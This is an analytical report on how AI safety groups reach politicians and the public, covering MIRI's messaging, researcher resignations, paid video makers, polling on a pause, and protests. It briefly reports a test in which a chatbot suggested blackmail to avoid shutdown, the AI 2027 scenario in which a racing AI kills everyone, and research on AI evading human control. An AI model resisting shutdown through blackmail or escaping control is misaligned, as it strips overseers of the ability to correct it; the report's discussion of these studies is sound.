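García Martínez shows politicians newspaper cuttings to convince them that their constituents care about AI, so her lobbying depends partly on what newspapers print. Other safety groups try to reach the public directly through books, films and online video. MIRI (2026) reports that its communications team had grown from 5 people to 13 by March 2026. But none of the groups has reported an audience close to that of a single post in September 2026 by a researcher who had just quit his job.

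### How a warning becomes news

A warning usually starts with an event or a person worth quoting. A reporter then has to think it is news and put it in a form people will read or watch, and other outlets have to repeat it. David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI went through all these stages in a week.

Robinson had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained his departure in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main argument, that releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the systems become more capable. Business Insider broke the news that he had left, and TechCrunch summarised the essay the same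 day. By the next day the British entertainment site LADbible had covered the story in *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026). A week after the essay came out, Simon interviewed him for American public radio in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That answer nearly describes the method Robinson was criticising, but it is short enough for every outlet to print.

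Safety groups can help at each stage. They offer reporters briefings, experts to interview and introductions to people inside the companies. Some also compile documents. In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files", a long dossier on OpenAI's leadership and commitment to safety. Fortune (2025) reported that it drew on legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters. Most reporters could have found these sources themselves but would not have had the time.

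Groups also supply quick reactions and well-timed events. Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, responded to the September resignation with a press release, *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*. The Center for AI Safety joined a statement attacking Anthropic's reputation for safety. It announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) on 18 November, when reporters were already writing about the company's share sale.

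Once a safety organisation has given material to a reporter, it has no say over the headline or which critics the reporter calls. It also can't stop bigger stories from pushing the story out of the news.

### Why MIRI chose to be blunt

The *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* names policymakers and their staff as MIRI's main audience. Since some of them cannot judge a technical argument, MIRI also wants to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience. It wants the public to listen because elected politicians try to please their constituents. It keeps talking to technical readers, partly because they are the ones who can find mistakes in its case. It does not expect to convince most AI experts and does not think it has to.

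Several people advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and to save its credibility for requests that might succeed. It declined because many other groups already take the diplomatic approach, including some whose staff privately agree with MIRI. It also argued that audiences know when someone is manipulating them, and that a mild message will not persuade anyone to pass a law as drastic as the one MIRI wants. It accepts that some people may dismiss it or stop inviting it for a while.

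The first reason is the strongest, because it holds even if bluntness would be a mistake for most groups. The second is a psychological claim for which MIRI offers no evidence. MIRI admits in its strategy that it is hard to measure how well different channels work. At the end of 2025, it was still looking for someone to find out which arguments were succeeding.

Bluntness has helped with at least one audience. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* recalls asking MIRI, on behalf of a funder, what it had that better-connected groups lacked, and being told "moral clarity".

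MIRI divides its output into "rock" content, such as books and websites that stay useful for years, and "wave" content, which responds to the news. Somebody might hear a MIRI researcher on a talk show, look up the book, and then subscribe to a newsletter that reminds them of the subject. In 2024 MIRI decided to start with rock content, because a talk show achieves little if interested listeners find nothing good to read afterwards. In 2026 MIRI announced that it had added AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis.

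MIRI chose not to build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because others were already doing so and because it thinks that by the time anyone can demonstrate the most dangerous abilities, it will be too late. For reporters, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a more convincing demonstration than a campaign group could have staged.

### A best-seller and a documentary

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) was the main attempt to reach a mass audience. Published on 16 September 2025, it argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached number 7 on the New York Times list for print and e-book nonfiction and number 8 among hardcovers. Those rankings measure sales relative to other books in a given week, so they don't show how many people bought it. Shortly before publication it had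 about 5,000 pre-orders, which would be a small readership for a book meant to change world politics.

The authors' interviews reached far more people than the book did. MIRI (2025) reports that they drew millions of views on programmes such as The Ezra Klein Show and Hank Green's YouTube channel. Publication gave producers a reason to invite the authors that month, and listeners knew the conclusion from the title before the interview began. MIRI says producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned.

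The Atlantic's review of the book was hostile, while those in The Spectator and the San Francisco Chronicle were favourable. In Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier objected that Yudkowsky had developed his argument when he expected programmers to write AI by hand, yet had reached the same conclusion about neural networks trained on human writing. His defenders reply that the argument never depended on the design, because any system capable enough to do what people want from superintelligence would be very hard to give the right goals. Few people who only saw the book's title on a talk show would have learned of this dispute.

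MIRI reports that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. One of them, Brad Sherman, held up a copy at a hearing in January 2026 and announced the next month that he was working on legislation to keep AI controllable. This is better evidence of influence than a sales ranking, but legislators tend to be polite to authors, and MIRI had an incentive to report their praise. The book did less for fundraising. MIRI's December 2025 appeal raised just over $1.8 million of its $6 million target.

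The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* came out in March 2026. Its director, Daniel Roher, asks people across the field whether AI will turn out well, while he and his wife prepare for a baby. Two MIRI staff members gave interviews for the film, but MIRI did not produce it. MIRI asked its supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend, because early sales affect how many cinemas show a film and for how long. It also offered advice, and possibly money, to anyone who wanted to buy out a cinema. This is ordinary film promotion, but it means that the opening weekend's sales partly reflected how well the movement could organise its own members.

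### A forecast written as a story

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research month by month while China tries to catch up, partly by stealing a model. In one of the two endings, the company slows down and keeps control, and in the other it races on and the AI kills everyone.

*AI 2027* has a plot, a villain and dates, which gave reporters more to work with than a technical paper about automated research would have. The New York Times covered it on the day it came out. The following month Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, made a video about it that got millions of views, and later made another about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The scenario also made Kokotajlo well known, which helps explain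 why a Senate subcommittee and the podcaster Joe Rogan both wanted to hear from him in September 2026.

The dates in AI 2027 let officials compare the story with what happens, but they also make it easy to misread the story as a firm prediction. The authors thought 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for the main events, though several of them expected those events somewhat later. They have since moved their forecasts both earlier and later, but the title has stayed the same.

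### Paying people who already have an audience

Books and films take years, so some groups pay established video makers to cover AI. These video makers can also reach far more people than a group's own channel. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that all the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total. One collaboration that ControlAI paid for drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's science series SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million.

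The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley trains people who already make videos about other subjects, from climate change to romance novels. For eight weeks, 60% of what they publish has to be about AI's effects on society, which can include automation at work as well as extinction. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, mostly discusses jobs. Her audience, which is about 70% women and includes many viewers in East Africa, would probably never come across a MIRI newsletter.

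Jeffrey Ladish used to work on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, which studies how AI systems can evade human control. He told the fellows that the field needs them because there is now plenty of research and too few people who can explain it. He learned to explain it by talking to strangers in bars and airports, who did not know the technical terms but became curious when he said that "we might all die".

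Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He said hardly anyone watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. The video then reached 10 million views. People who saw only the title would not have known that the detail came from an artificial test.

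### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* reports that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive the same day, so a respected outlet covered the news from the start. The post had nearly 76 million views by the morning and more than 115 million a day later.

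*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the moment with earlier resignations. Jan Leike said much the same when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" when he left Anthropic in February 2026.

| Item | Views reported |
|---|---|
| All videos on ControlAI's own channel, 2025 and early 2026 | 8,000 |
| Sharma's resignation post | 1 million in 48 hours |
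| SciShow episode sponsored by ControlAI | 1.8 million |
| Trailer for *The AI Doc* | 5.8 million |
| Leike's resignation post | 6.1 million |
| Spartz's video about the blackmail experiment | 10 million |
| Coxon's resignation post | 115 million |

These figures measure different things. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, even if they scroll past it, and can count the same person many times. A YouTube viewer has usually chosen to start the video. If one in fifty of the views on X came from somebody who read the post carefully, Coxon had about 2.3 million careful readers, not many more than the SciShow episode had viewers. Some reporters treated views as people. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight.

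Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the difference between Coxon's reception and Sharma's. One is that Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime, so more of them were ready to believe the worst of AI companies. The other is an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Cascades spread true and false claims equally well, so the size of Coxon's audience does not show that he was right. A third likely reason is that Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and another senior researcher, Samuel Marks, said that the more senior the employee, the more worried they generally were. A company can dismiss a former employee as mistaken or bitter much more easily than it can dismiss the head of its own alignment research.

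Anthropic did not respond to reporters at first. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that it then said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It added that the industry should adopt a lawful way to coordinate the pace of powerful model releases. Anthropic therefore answered a charge of recklessness partly by repeating its request for help with slowing down, a request that Coxon would find hard to oppose.

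Politicians reacted to the post within two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress on AI, and in Britain the former minister Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence. Bernie Sanders's office had announced his planned bill to pause AI five days before the post, although some accounts credit the post with prompting it. Senators were also already asking OpenAI about Hugging Face. The post seems to have brought many more people into an argument that had already begun in Congress.

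A commentary in Fortune (2026) called the post the first AI warning to go truly mainstream, but criticised it for leaving readers asking what to do. A campaign group would have added a petition or a bill to support, though that might have made the post look like lobbying.

### What insiders know

Coxon told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He had worked there for only four months, and he worried that the pressure to race would eventually make the company cut corners. The headline called him a whistleblower, which would lead most readers to expect evidence of wrongdoing. His post is better evidence of what researchers believe than of what Anthropic had done.

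The same problem came up in 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter about the risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for giving few details. The employees replied, in effect, that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. Staff still have reason to be careful. According to Bot Mutiny, the Wall Street Journal reported shortly before Robinson left that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Robinson could be more specific than Coxon because he had spent years working on the reports he criticised.

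On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Resignations make news and deprive the companies of skilled staff and some of their credibility. But if everyone took his advice at once, the public would get one prominent warning and then lose its best-informed sources. Coxon's post would have been less convincing if Hubinger and Marks had already left. Employees who stay can also object to a particular decision before the company carries it out.

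### Who pays for the coverage

Some donors who fear advanced AI also fund journalism about it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, pays for reporters to cover AI in established newsrooms for several months to a year, and gives grants for individual stories. Its funders have included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

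Critics see a conflict of interest even if no donor reads a draft, because a donor who decides which subject gets more reporters has already influenced the news. Tarbell answers that its donors have no say over stories, and the newsrooms edit the work themselves. These safeguards protect individual articles better than the overall balance of coverage. However, few newsrooms can afford an AI specialist, and without outside money many would rely more heavily on what AI companies tell them. The companies also have ties to the press. The Inquirer's article about paid video makers includes a disclosure that The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI.

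The industry's allies also pay video makers. Obsolete reports that Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the Leading the Future network, had a marketing agency offer deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. At that price, the Future of Life Institute's monthly budget would buy 20 videos. The agency also approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers such campaigns, and she wrote about it for WIRED.

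For viewers, the most important things are that the video maker discloses the payment and remains free to disagree. Green clearly does remain free to disagree. He told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, and he has interviewed critics of AI hype. A less established creator who depends on the next grant might find it harder to say such a thing.

### Charges of alarmism and free publicity

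The Inquirer reported in April that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. Most of the people giving the warnings would accept that, if "imminent" means from today's models. Hubinger said current models posed little risk but he was worried about their successors. But "AI could kill all humans" fits in a headline much more easily than an explanation of which future systems might do it and when. Campaigners who know this and choose the shorter version are partly responsible for the resulting misunderstanding.

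Some critics think the language itself is dangerous. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary talk from "doomers". An account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The book argues for an international agreement, and one man's crime is weak evidence of its effect on other readers. Still, people who tell a mass audience that everyone may soon die should expect a few listeners to take it as a reason for violence, and should say plainly that it isn't one.

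Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy thinks the money on both sides has polarised the subject, so that officials either embrace AI safety or resist it, while AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention.

The investor Michael Burry makes the opposite charge, that frightening stories are good publicity for companies about to sell shares. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) replies that its reporters had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. It also concedes that nobody outside can check warnings this vague. Coxon's own answer was that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gained nothing from raising the company's value. He did still own a stake in OpenAI.

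Sincere people can still give AI companies free advertising. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than the resignation and treated them almost as a threat. If many readers reacted as he did, the publicity did little to help Anthropic. Kokotajlo denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the companies, but he thinks many are too friendly with them and too reluctant to propose anything that would seriously hurt the companies' business. The November statement against Anthropic was an attempt to show that at least some safety groups were willing to propose such measures.

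## What the public thinks and what changes its mind

Most Americans wanted AI development to slow down long before Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread in September 2026. Public Citizen (2026) lists a YouGov poll from August 2023 in which 72% of voters preferred slowing it down. Later surveys have given similar results, but very few people vote on the issue or join a protest about it. The harder task for safety groups is to make some of the majority who already agree with them care enough to act.

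### Support for a pause or a ban

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the adults AP-NORC interviewed in late September 2026 thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, while a quarter thought the pace was about right. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, recruits its panel by random sampling, which is usually more reliable than polling people who sign up online. In May, before the attack on Hugging Face, 71% had told YouGov that AI was moving too fast (*Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, Tech Newsday, 2026). The two pollsters use different methods, so concern may not have fallen over the summer, but the summer's events clearly did not create it.

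In a survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, 58% of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) both found about two-thirds of respondents in favour of a pause.

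| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | How fast is AI developing in the US? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 US voters | Should companies build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% opposed |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | US adults | Should there be an immediate pause until safety is proven? | Just under two-thirds in favour |
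| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | Should there be a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place? | 67% in favour, 16% opposed |
| YouGov, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should the law ban smarter-than-human AI? | 60% in favour |

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition, as does ControlAI, which commissioned the British poll. Their results are close to those of the other pollsters, so sponsorship probably explains little of the support. Slightly leading questions are common, though. Verasight began its question by telling respondents that "some experts" had proposed a pause, without mentioning that other experts oppose one.

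*UK Compass* describes a survey of 2,774 adults in Britain who had to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six subjects, including child safety, copyright and access to health records. A majority chose safety on each. None of the subjects was superintelligence, so the survey is better evidence of a general preference for caution than of support for any particular limit.

Chinese opinion is harder to compare. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% of Americans. But Ipsos reaches mostly urban, educated people in China, and someone who likes a translation app may still want limits on superintelligence. Even so, these figures give little reason to expect public pressure on Beijing to slow down.

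### Three answers from the same voters

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which studies opinion on advanced AI, asked 1,007 likely American voters several questions about much the same idea. It reported the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| What voters had to decide | For the limit | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% | 8% |
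| A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| The same ban, or mandatory safety and security standards | 21% | 66% |

Campaigners can cite polling in which 82% of voters want to hold back superintelligence, while opponents can cite polling in which only 21% want a ban. The 82% figure is probably too high, because people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when no drawbacks are mentioned. The other two questions also proposed a stricter measure, a ban on any system more powerful than today's.

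The fall from 63% to 21% is simpler to explain, because only the alternative to the ban changed. The AI Policy Institute interprets support for the ban as mostly a rejection of having no rules. Legislators can usually choose a milder bill too, so 21% is probably the best guide to how a ban would do against one. But the question described standards that would stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control. MIRI wants a halt because it believes nobody knows how to write standards that would do this. Voters who chose the standards weren't asked what they would want if the standards failed.

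Questions about China vary in the same way. In November 2025 the industry group TechNet told voters that other countries might be moving faster on AI and so threatening America's long-term security, and 69% were concerned (TechNet, *National Tracking Poll*, 2025). A month later Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose care. A voter could easily give both answers, because people can worry about China in the first question without giving anything up, but have to decide in the second which danger matters more.

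### AI and the 2026 midterms

A person can want AI to slow down and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. Pollsters therefore measure an issue's salience, meaning how important people think it is compared with other issues. In a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In NBC's exit polls, voters were most concerned about the economy (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*).

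CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the CBS exit polls, though not the most crucial issue. This result looks very different at first because voters can call several issues major factors but can name only one as the most important, and because data centres are a much more familiar thing to object to than AI in general. According to Mills, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November.

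Surveys that don't ask about priorities can make AI look like a decisive issue. In one poll that Public Citizen cites, 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". The wording includes a reason to favor that candidate and mentions no other policy on which the candidates might differ.

If an issue decides 1% of votes and those votes split 70 to 30 in favour of candidates who want strict rules, those candidates would gain about 0.4 points on their opponents compared with an even split. That would change only a very close race. Some politicians still took a hard line on data centres, including the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). They won for many reasons, but other candidates are likely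 to copy them.

Voters also have no clear preference between the parties on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. A politician who became known for handling AI well could therefore gain support without having to overcome the other party's lead.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of the safety movement have long argued that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments on 10,800 people, most of them American, and published the results as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

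Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, one group about extinction from AI, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

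The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. That is 6–7% of the scale's range, a modest change for a few minutes' reading. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18, though the third gave much weaker evidence of this.

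One result could support the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the seriousness of present harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and we would expect three or four of that many tests to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the threshold. It did not reappear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

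The distraction argument therefore looks weak for individual readers. Institutions could be different, because a minister with one bill to pass or a foundation with a fixed budget may have to choose between two dangers that a reader can worry about together. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and leaves open whether extinction warnings affect which harms regulators and funders attend to.

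Participants also considered present harms more likely than extinction, even after reading about extinction. A group that wants to raise alarm about superintelligence has to convince people of the danger as well as tell them about it.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about something else. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages on six themes in October 2025. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. In the survey, 1,063 Americans saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times and so saw every message three or four times.

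Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last by average score, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked extinction fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced. They add that public searches for AI regulation stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

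The survey shows which messages people like best, but a popular message may only repeat what they already believe. A message about extinction could rank lower and still change more minds. The survey also tested only three messages per theme, so a single unpopular one, about an AI therapist, sharply lowered the mental-health theme's result. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw job loss as a political matter, since many thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about jobs may therefore prompt fewer letters to legislators than their ranking suggests.

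Another test suggests that a real event changes how people respond to extinction warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to rate a script as they heard it. The first script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious then replaced the quotes with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed implausible to them.

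This was not a randomised experiment, and Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, so some of the change may have had other causes. Engagious's summary names no client, but the purpose of the study was to find a persuasive case for safety rules. The result is still a useful warning for ControlAI, which opens its briefings with a list of scientists and chief executives. Such a list may work better on politicians than on conservative voters, who seem to want an example of something that has already gone wrong.

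Conservatives in these groups also preferred specific measures, such as an emergency off switch, to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals asked who would regulate the regulators.

### How much a talk or an article changes

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the same people before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026, asking how large they thought the risk was, how confident they were, and how much priority it deserved. Surveys like this can show that an audience changed its mind, but they are a poor guide to the wider public because people who go to a talk about extinction are not typical. They also lack a comparison group that heard about something else.

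In *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot test by Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes reading about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal rules. But they were reporting their own change just after reading material plainly meant to change them, and many would have guessed which answer the researcher hoped for. Hoes and Gilardi compared people who read different things, a method much less prone to this bias, and found much smaller effects.

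All these tests measured opinions soon after people saw the message, and the effects may fade. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby found in 2018 that newspaper opinion pieces on American policy changed readers' views, and that roughly half of the effect remained after ten days, with little further loss after a month. If warnings about AI fade at the same rate, the 0.28 points in the Zurich experiment would fall to about 0.14. To sustain the effect, a campaign would have to keep reaching the same people, which a viral post does not do.

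### Local groups, marches and hunger strikes

Public opinion affects politicians more when people act on it. PauseAI has local groups in several countries, whose volunteers hand out leaflets, write to their representatives and hold small demonstrations. Its most effective protests have made a narrow complaint. In June 2025, members held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking a promise by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a full safety report. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed a PauseAI letter making the same accusation. Anyone who thought companies should keep their promises could support it without having a view on human extinction.

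StopAI, a smaller American group, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence and uses civil disobedience. Its members have repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. Some planned to argue in court that breaking the law was necessary to prevent a greater harm. A trial lets the group make its case to the public even if the defendants lose.

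In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, one of StopAI's founders, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and two other men soon started one outside Google DeepMind in London. Reichstadter continued for about a month. One of the London strikers stopped after about a week for health reasons, and the other stopped after 16 days. They wanted Demis Hassabis to say that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to stop too, but DeepMind did not give them that statement. In January 2026, an interviewer in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined, and he said he thought so. The strikers may have helped to make this a normal question to ask him, but other people had been asking similar questions since 2023.

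In February 2026, a few hundred people marched through London's King's Cross with PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, in what MIT Technology Review called one of the biggest protests against AI so far. In March, about 200 people marched between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask each company to promise to stop development if its rivals did. The demand suits an assurance game, because a developer can make that promise and lose nothing if its rivals refuse.

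These crowds were tiny compared with the number of people who agree with them. If AP-NORC's 64% is right, roughly 170 million American adults think AI is developing too fast. Most of them have no obvious reason to march, since marching cannot get them anything as concrete as stopping a building from going up at the end of their road.

### Does disruption help moderate groups?

The best evidence on whether radicals help a movement's moderates comes from experiments by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, which found that extreme tactics helped but extreme demands did not. The 2,772 participants read about a moderate group, always described the same way, and a radical group whose tactics and demands varied. Extreme tactics, such as damaging property, made the moderates seem less radical by comparison.

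The same effect seems to occur outside experiments, though it is small. Ostarek and colleagues used YouGov surveys from before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

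For AI, this suggests that StopAI's blockades might help PauseAI, but only if the public can tell the groups apart. Few people could name any AI safety group. If people see everyone who fears AI as one movement, disruption may damage all the groups. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme protests reduced support for the movement carrying them out, even among people who already sympathised with its cause.

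Hunger strikes fit neither pattern well, because the strikers harm only themselves. Violence is a much bigger danger to the movement. In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after a report that someone formerly associated with StopAI had threatened to harm employees. StopAI repeated its commitment to nonviolence. Even if violence made moderates look better by comparison, it could injure people, and it would give companies a good reason to refuse to meet protesters.

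### Partisan division and fatigue

AI could become a partisan subject, as climate change did in the United States. In the AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same question about regulation twice, so its figures are better for judging a trend. Between February–March and June–July 2026, the share of Democrats who thought the government had done too little rose from 77% to 80%, and the share of Republicans rose from 53% to 58%. The gap narrowed from 24 points to 22, a change too small to mean much.

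Party leaders could quickly widen the partisan gap. If Democrats make AI limits part of their programme while Trump calls such limits a globalist scheme, many voters will take their party's side. The gap also depends on the issue. Democrats and Republicans give AP-NORC nearly the same answers about keeping AI under human control, but they disagree about environmental harm. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, report that 53% of Americans are now very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier, and that Democrats account for much of the rise. A campaign that relies on this concern would probably attract more people in total but fewer Republicans.

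Repeated warnings might also wear people out. A warning that gives a date loses credibility if nothing happens by then, and people can easily put off worrying about one that doesn't. So far, though, Americans have not become calmer as they get used to AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that they liked AI less even as they used it more. In that poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

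Support for strict rules may still weaken as people become more familiar with AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy AI users said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of non-users. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters over 65 were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 41% of those under 35 were. Safety groups depend heavily on older people, who have less experience with AI and fewer years left to vote.

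### Fear that speeds up the race

Campaigners who warn that superintelligence could overpower any army might convince people that their own country should build it first, which would increase support for the race they want to slow. Governments are more likely to reason this way than voters are. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes a February survey of 1,741 voters, who consistently preferred safety rules even when warned that America might lose its lead.

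In the Engagious focus groups, some conservative men feared that American rules would not bind China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 55% of voters wanted to coordinate with allies on standards, compared with 71% who wanted mandatory tests before release. Among Republicans, 72% supported export controls on AI and 49% supported coordination with allies. Alarm about AI seems to produce more support for rules at home and for keeping the technology from rivals than for working with other countries, which a long slowdown would need.

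A message about losing a race to China may win more Republican votes for a testing law, but it makes a treaty with China harder to defend later. Campaigners can reduce this problem by describing an uncontrolled AI system as dangerous to whoever builds it.

### Allies with different aims

Groups that fear extinction could ally with parents, trade unions, artists and opponents of data centres, who outnumber them. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that people who worry about one danger from AI usually become more open to others. Hoes and Gilardi's results are at least consistent with this, since the extinction headlines did not reliably reduce other worries. The Engagious script begins with jobs, children and privacy, and mentions extinction only once the audience's trust is established.

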